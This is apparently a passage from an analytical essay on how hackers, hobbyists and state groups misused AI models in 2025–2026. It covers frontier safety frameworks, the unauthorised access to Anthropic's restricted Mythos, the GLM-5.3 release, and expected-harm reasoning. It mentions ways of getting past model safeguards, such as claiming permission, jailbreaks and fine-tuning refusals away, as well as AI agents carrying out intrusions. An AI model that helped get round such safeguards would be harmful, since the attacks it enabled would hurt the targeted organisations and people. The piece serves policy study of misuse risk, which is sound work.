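Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Its more powerful Fable and Mythos models appear in only one case, which involved illicit distillation (training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities), not hacking. By contrast, hobbyists tend to try new image and video models within hours or days of release.

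The cases show that hackers used weaker models than the best available, but they don't show that those models were older. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are product lines that Anthropic regularly updates. Anthropic didn't give the versions used in the hacking cases, so some of the hackers may have been using a model released only days earlier. Anthropic also published only its most notable cases, so somebody may have misused Fable in a small way without appearing in the report.

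Restricted access is part of the explanation, since Anthropic initially gave Mythos only to selected organisations. There is direct evidence that the restriction stopped at least one person. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking platforms attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, with the stated goal of getting access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes without success, but stole customers' keys to other models and used them to continue the attacks.

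Stolen keys were common in these cases. The activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on them, and ShinyHunters affiliates switched to victims' keys when they found any. A stolen key gives access to whatever models its owner can use, so these hackers didn't always have a free choice of model. Stolen keys also make it harder to establish who misused a model first, because the activity initially appears to come from the customer.

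Safeguards are a second possible reason. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic's most capable models have filters that block prohibited hacking requests as they arrive. Anthropic credits such safeguards with greatly reducing what Fable and Mythos can do for an attacker. But it published no count of blocked attempts on these models, so outsiders can't tell whether the filters stopped many hackers or few tried. Talos found that safeguards generally gave little protection, and that claiming to have permission was often enough to get past them. Its findings cover many models and don't show how well the newest filters work.

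Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed. The Vietnamese campaign lasted nine months, so a campaign of similar length that began using a new model in spring 2026 could easily be missing from a report that ends in August. But misuse of any model takes time to detect, and Anthropic did find other operations that took place in 2026. Undetected misuse could be the main reason only if Anthropic were much worse at monitoring its strongest models than its ordinary ones, and it has every incentive to watch the strongest ones more closely.

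The remaining possibility is that weaker models were good enough, and several cases support it. GTG-1002 and the extortionist both succeeded with models from 2025. APT28 used a model small enough to run on a single powerful computer. Google found that PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, used one of the cheapest versions of Gemini. When a model refused to help a Spanish-speaking hacker in the Talos collection, he switched to one without safeguards rather than to a more advanced one.

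The distillation case also fits this explanation. Someone who wants to copy a model's abilities has a strong reason to choose the best model, while a thief needs only one that can get into a poorly protected network. Anthropic notes that the attacks relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and outdated software.

The most likely explanation is that access to stronger models is restricted and weaker ones are good enough. How much safeguards contribute is unknown. The two main causes reinforce each other, because a hacker has little reason to spend weeks trying to reach a restricted model when an available one already works. That could change once defenders use AI to fix the easy weaknesses, or if an open-weight model matches the restricted models' hacking ability without any access controls.

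## 2023–2026: the misusers that release decisions plan for

Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because of what hackers might do with it, before there was any record of misuse. Since 2023 the leading developers have prepared for such decisions with written policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks. These set thresholds based on what kinds of harm a model could help particular kinds of people cause. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back.

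### Novices, experts and state programmes

Developers describe the misuser most precisely when the misuse involves biological or chemical weapons. The table uses 2025 versions of their frameworks, which they revise often.

| Framework | Less capable misuser | More capable misuser |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | someone with a basic relevant technical background who makes a known weapon | an expert who makes a new one |
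| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | a state programme with moderate resources |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* | someone with few resources | not named |
| Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* | people of low or moderate skill | highly skilled people |

For hacking, the thresholds mostly specify a task rather than a type of attacker. OpenAI's first threshold is a model that could automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's is a model that cuts the cost of a major attack by a factor of ten or more, and Meta's is one that could break into a company network that follows good security practice. Leaving out the attacker makes sense because the agent cases of 2025 and 2026 suggest that the type of attacker is a poor guide to how sophisticated an attack will be.

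Most of the first people to misuse a new model would fall far short of these thresholds. OpenAI applies its framework to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Americans reported $893 million in AI-related losses to the FBI for 2025, and even a hundred times that amount would be below OpenAI's threshold for damage.

Developers handle sexual images, harassment and most fraud outside these frameworks, mainly through usage policies that they enforce with filters and account bans. A model that crosses a framework threshold may not be released until the developer adds safeguards, but a customer who breaks a usage policy loses an account while the model stays on sale. Developers sometimes plan for frequent misuse before a release, as OpenAI did when it removed explicit images from DALL-E 2's training data. Usage policies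 are hardest to enforce on open-weight models, because there is no account to ban.

Meta's framework covers one ordinary crime, long-running scams such as romance fraud, if a model could automate them on a scale that causes widespread economic damage. Two developers changed how their frameworks treat propaganda in 2025. OpenAI removed persuasion in April and left it to usage rules and investigators, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in September.

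### What a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea of marginal risk into a six-step test for open-weight models. The assessor first names the threat, the likely misuser and their resources, since a lone hacker and a state agency would commit the same crime differently. The next two steps are to identify the harm that already happens without open models and the defences that already exist. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models make things worse, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and lists the assumptions behind the answer.

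Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to fake sexual images and found considerable marginal risk, because open models had made the images much easier to produce and victims had few ways to stop them. They found little marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because hackers already had other tools and defenders could use the same models. The second judgement was about the models of early 2024, which could not build a working attack by themselves.

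The result depends heavily on the baseline, as it did with GPT-2. If a developer compares a new open-weight model with everything already free to download, each release makes the next one look safer.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, used the same idea in July 2024. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, considered fake sexual images and child abuse material as well as weapons and hacking. The agency concluded that the evidence was not strong enough either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed warning signs, and act if the risks grew. Fake nudes were among the best-documented harms by then, but restricting open weights would have affected every user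 of open models, and older image models would have stayed in circulation anyway.

### The attacker OpenAI simulated

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they first trained the model to stop refusing requests. They then trained one version on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises that involve finding hidden data on a deliberately insecure system.

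The test assumed an attacker with expert knowledge of machine learning, good training software, relevant data and a large computing budget. In both biology and hacking, the altered model did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" threshold. Compared with open-weight models from other developers, it was slightly better at some biology tasks but did not advance hacking much. OpenAI used these results when deciding to publish the weights.

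Simulating an expert makes sense even though the "High" threshold for biology concerns novices. One capable attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model and share the result, as hobbyists do on Civitai, and a novice can then download it. The simulation therefore gives an upper limit on what others could do with the model, provided that OpenAI's staff were at least as skilled as anyone who would try and that training methods didn't improve much afterwards. The second condition becomes less likely to hold every month, and a developer can't revisit the release decision.

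### Mythos and the private forum

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), it was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, so it gave the model only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

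Unauthorised users apparently gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published two weeks later, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the announcement. One worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) adds that the group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a training-data company.

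SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access is well established. Anthropic said at the time only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier. The claim that nobody in the group used Mythos for hacking is less well supported, since it comes from the same anonymous source.

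If the claim is true, this broke Anthropic's rules but was hardly a misuse of the model. Still, the first people to get past the restriction were an online community, as with the leaks of Stable Diffusion and LLaMA, rather than the ransomware gangs or spies it was meant to stop. They got in through a contractor's access, while a criminal who had attacked about 30 AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model had failed to get one.

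In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted companies and Fable 5, a similar model with extra safeguards, to the public. About a week later it shut off access to both because the US government had placed export controls on them. Techdirt reports that the government acted because of a jailbreak that Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, had reported to it. A jailbreak shows what somebody could get a model to do, so in Goldstein and Sastry's terms the government acted on plausibility, perhaps with some evidence of performance.

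### GLM-5.3 without a gate

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai rewarded the model in training for finding flaws but did not intend it to become so good at exploiting them. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on a test of exploiting flaws.

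Two weeks is a very short delay for an irreversible decision. It gave Z.ai time to test the model with partners, but Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques still got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. All five researchers published this work through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so an independent check would be useful. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has provided part of one. It also assessed GLM-5.3's hacking ability, and its earlier *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* had called the previous model's safeguards "mixed".

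The lag between open and closed models gives some idea of how long a restriction can delay misuse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the best open models of mid-2026 four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index from the research group Epoch AI.

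Six or seven months before August is January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos. GLM-5.3 was therefore probably somewhat weaker than Mythos on this index, although both could build complete attacks. Defenders had Mythos for less than five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. That was enough time to find thousands of flaws, but getting every affected organisation to install the repairs takes longer.

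### "Black October"

On 21 and 22 October 2026 there were several alarming security announcements, which people online began calling "Black October". The best-known was PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who called these the most serious two days in the history of the field. The article also points out that a newly disclosed flaw is not an attack, and that the events had little in common.

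Defenders found PHP2Shell with AI. According to Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, the Californian security firm Calif found the flaws with an OpenAI model, and Wiz, a Google-owned security company, found them with a Gemini model. A 2024 audit had found one of the flaws, but the PHP developers had not fixed it because nobody could work out how to exploit it.

The defenders then failed to keep the flaws secret until the official fix was ready. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for releasing a video of the attack and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early. By the time the official fix came out on 21 October, somebody was already exploiting the flaws. Silcock, a software developer who says he is no security expert, doesn't name the attackers. They may have used AI to work out the details or simply read what had leaked. Frontier safety frameworks deal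 with people who want to cause harm and do little about well-meaning researchers who publish too soon.

Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an AI-written French summary of a newsletter, reports that the number of newly catalogued flaws had risen from about 4,000 a month in April to 15,000. It also cites the AI researcher Joshua Achiam, who counted only four of about 16 major incidents as events of that week, since the others had happened or come to light earlier. An automated summary is a poor source for exact figures, but the general point matches Silcock's account, in which much of the panic was about repairs and disclosures.

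Someone used the confusion in at least one more case. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports an attempted break-in at the project behind a popular version of Linux, and says the project rebuilt its server afterwards. The article does not establish whether the attacker was a student or an intelligence service.

### The attackers investigators could describe

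Investigators learned much more about several other groups that autumn.

| Active | Who | Models | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–August 2026 | four groups, working in Chinese, Spanish and English, Indonesian, and Russian | mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | at least 15 Argentine health organisations, among others |
| disclosed in October 2026 | affiliates of the INC and The Gentlemen ransomware groups | hosted commercial models | about 62 organisations targeted |
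| from 17 October 2026 | Vapor Panda, a group linked to China | DeepSeek and one other commercial model | more than 200 organisations targeted |

The security firm CrowdStrike identified the four groups in the first row, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which draws on a WIRED article. Two of them built sophisticated software around their models. The Russian-speaking and Indonesian-speaking groups showed less skill but still broke into several targets. The groups' languages don't establish whether any of them worked for a government.

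The ransomware affiliates are criminals. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes 133 recorded sessions in which a human operator approved each step and the agents carried it out.

Vapor Panda is the best candidate for a state actor. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the group's use of ARTEX, an AI agent software, to spy on valuable targets. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the group gained deep access to the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, but no government or victim has confirmed CrowdStrike's attribution. Le Fil IA reports a similar finding from Microsoft, that a China-aligned group Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX against more than 2,250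 Microsoft 365 customers. Security companies name hacking groups independently, so Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 could be the same group.

GLM-5.3 can't have played a part in most of the activity in the first row, because its weights weren't released until the end of August. For Vapor Panda, CrowdStrike named DeepSeek, a family of models that had been available for much longer. Like the hackers in Anthropic's reports, these attackers used models that were available and good enough.

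Researchers discovered every group in the table by reading files on servers the group had left open. The table therefore omits any group that secured its servers, whichever model it used.

### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

Some weeks before Black October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that the warnings about Mythos had been wrong. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold of ability, and that more than a month after the release of its weights there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, there would have been more security incidents but the world would have been "more or less fine". People who feared open-weight models had in effect made a testable prediction, and he expected it to prove false.

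Critics replied that hardly anyone had predicted a true disaster. On 30 October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) answered with quotations. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the consequences "could be severe" if such abilities spread. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", which Lambert considered more reasonable. Only Wiblin clearly forecast disaster, and he was talking about Mythos in April, not a comparable model in August.

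Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for a period when the whole software industry would have to make costly changes to how it works. He also stressed that an attack takes several steps, and that a model that finds a flaw has completed only one.

Lambert's evidence is weak mainly because of the five months between the two models. Defenders spent that time repairing flaws that Mythos had found. If Anthropic had published Mythos in April, attackers would have received it on the same day as defenders, before any of those flaws were repaired. The restriction that Lambert thought unnecessary may therefore partly explain why the weeks after GLM-5.3's release were quiet.

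The period was also short. If a careful state unit has a 5 percent chance of exposure each month, and it started using GLM-5.3 on the day the weights came out, the chance that anyone would have noticed by 30 October is about 10 percent. The lack of reports is better evidence about careless criminals, who were active that autumn and could not easily have hidden a sudden jump in their success from victims.

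On the same day as Lambert's second thoughts, Epoch AI published *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), which reports an experiment with GLM-5.3. The model used security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users, and built web pages that could steal a file from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work.

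The researchers meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but the imitation is only partly convincing. They spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, which included building a realistic test environment, and a novice couldn't have done that alone. But a novice who got the finished setup from someone else would need only the last $1,000. Customers of undressing services have relied on the same division of labour for years. The researchers spent a similar sum on Google's Chrome browser without producing a successful attack.

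Lambert cited the Firefox result in support of his view, because the hacker would still have to lure people to the page. Others could as easily cite it against him, since criminals have been luring people to web pages for decades. Epoch AI made no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders, which is the central disagreement. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, but another person quoted in the article called this overstated.

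CrowdStrike warned that hackers with little skill would probably become much more dangerous within a year (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*).

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The next strong open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released as a hosted model on 23 October 2026 before publishing the weights on 4 November. To limit misuse, Moonshot had tried to make the model worse at hacking by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data.

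Even so, the model may have been better at hacking than GLM-5.3, judging by early benchmark results that Ament and colleagues cited before the weights came out. Much of a model's ability to attack software is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product.

Stability AI had used the same approach in 2022, when it filtered nudity out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Nudity is easier to leave out, because a model can draw landscapes well without learning to draw naked people. Filtering training data has one advantage over refusals, which is that users can't talk the model out of it. But somebody with hacking data and the skill to fine-tune a large model could restore part of what Moonshot took out. So the measure mostly restrains people with little skill, unless someone shares a restored version with them.

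### Ten thousand hobbyists and one catastrophe

These decisions reflect two views of whom a developer should plan for. The first favors planning for those who repeatedly misuse models. The record contains vast numbers of fake nudes, scams and spam campaigns, with identifiable victims, while the novice with a biological weapon has so far appeared only in frameworks and experiments. Planning for him takes money, staff and political attention that could go to people who are being harmed now. The second view is that rare actors matter more, even if nobody has seen one, because they can do so much damage and because it is too late to plan once one has appeared.

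The dispute depends on how the total harm from many minor misusers compares with the expected harm from a small chance of severe misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 hobbyists will misuse a new model and each will do 1 unit of harm, for a total of 10,000 units. There is also a 2 percent chance that a single actor will use it to do 1,000,000 units of harm. The expected harm from that actor is 0.02 × 1,000,000, or 20,000 units, which is twice the hobbyists' total.

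The ranking reverses if the chance is below 1 percent. At 0.2 percent, the expected harm is only 2,000 units, and nobody can estimate such a probability well enough to distinguish 0.2 percent from 2 percent. This uncertainty is a fair objection to the second view, since people can justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough catastrophe. But the chance could also be 5 percent, because the estimate is equally uncertain in that direction.

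Waiting for evidence doesn't help much either. If each release has a 2 percent chance of attracting a severe actor, there is an 82 percent chance that ten releases will pass without one, leaving only hobbyists in the historical record. Someone who thought 2 percent and 0.2 percent equally likely before those ten releases should still give the higher figure a 45 percent probability afterwards. At the 2 percent rate, it would take 149 releases to have a 95 percent chance of at least one catastrophe.

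Decisions about where to spend effort should depend on how much harm a measure prevents, not on how much harm is expected from each kind of misuser. If a filter stops 80 percent of the hobbyists, it prevents 8,000 units of harm. If checks on customers reduce the chance of the catastrophe from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, they prevent 5,000, so the filter is the better choice even though the severe actor is the larger danger. If the checks halve the chance, they prevent 10,000 and are the better choice. A developer can often do both, for example by filtering out fake nudes and screening customers who want to work on viruses. The two views conflict mainly over open weights, where one decision applies to every kind of misuser at once.

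The example leaves out the possibility that safeguards have kept the severe actors away. Anthropic's strongest models rarely appear in its published hacking cases, but neither those cases nor the study of 832 banned accounts can show whether safeguards are the reason.

GLM-5.3 offers a better test, because its safeguards are weak and anyone can run it without them. If severe misuse doesn't follow, safeguards were probably not the main thing preventing it at that level of ability. But the test needs time, because misuse can stay hidden for years. At the same 5 percent monthly chance of exposure, a state unit that began in August 2026 would have a 71 percent chance of being exposed by August 2028, when GLM-5.3 will be long out of date.
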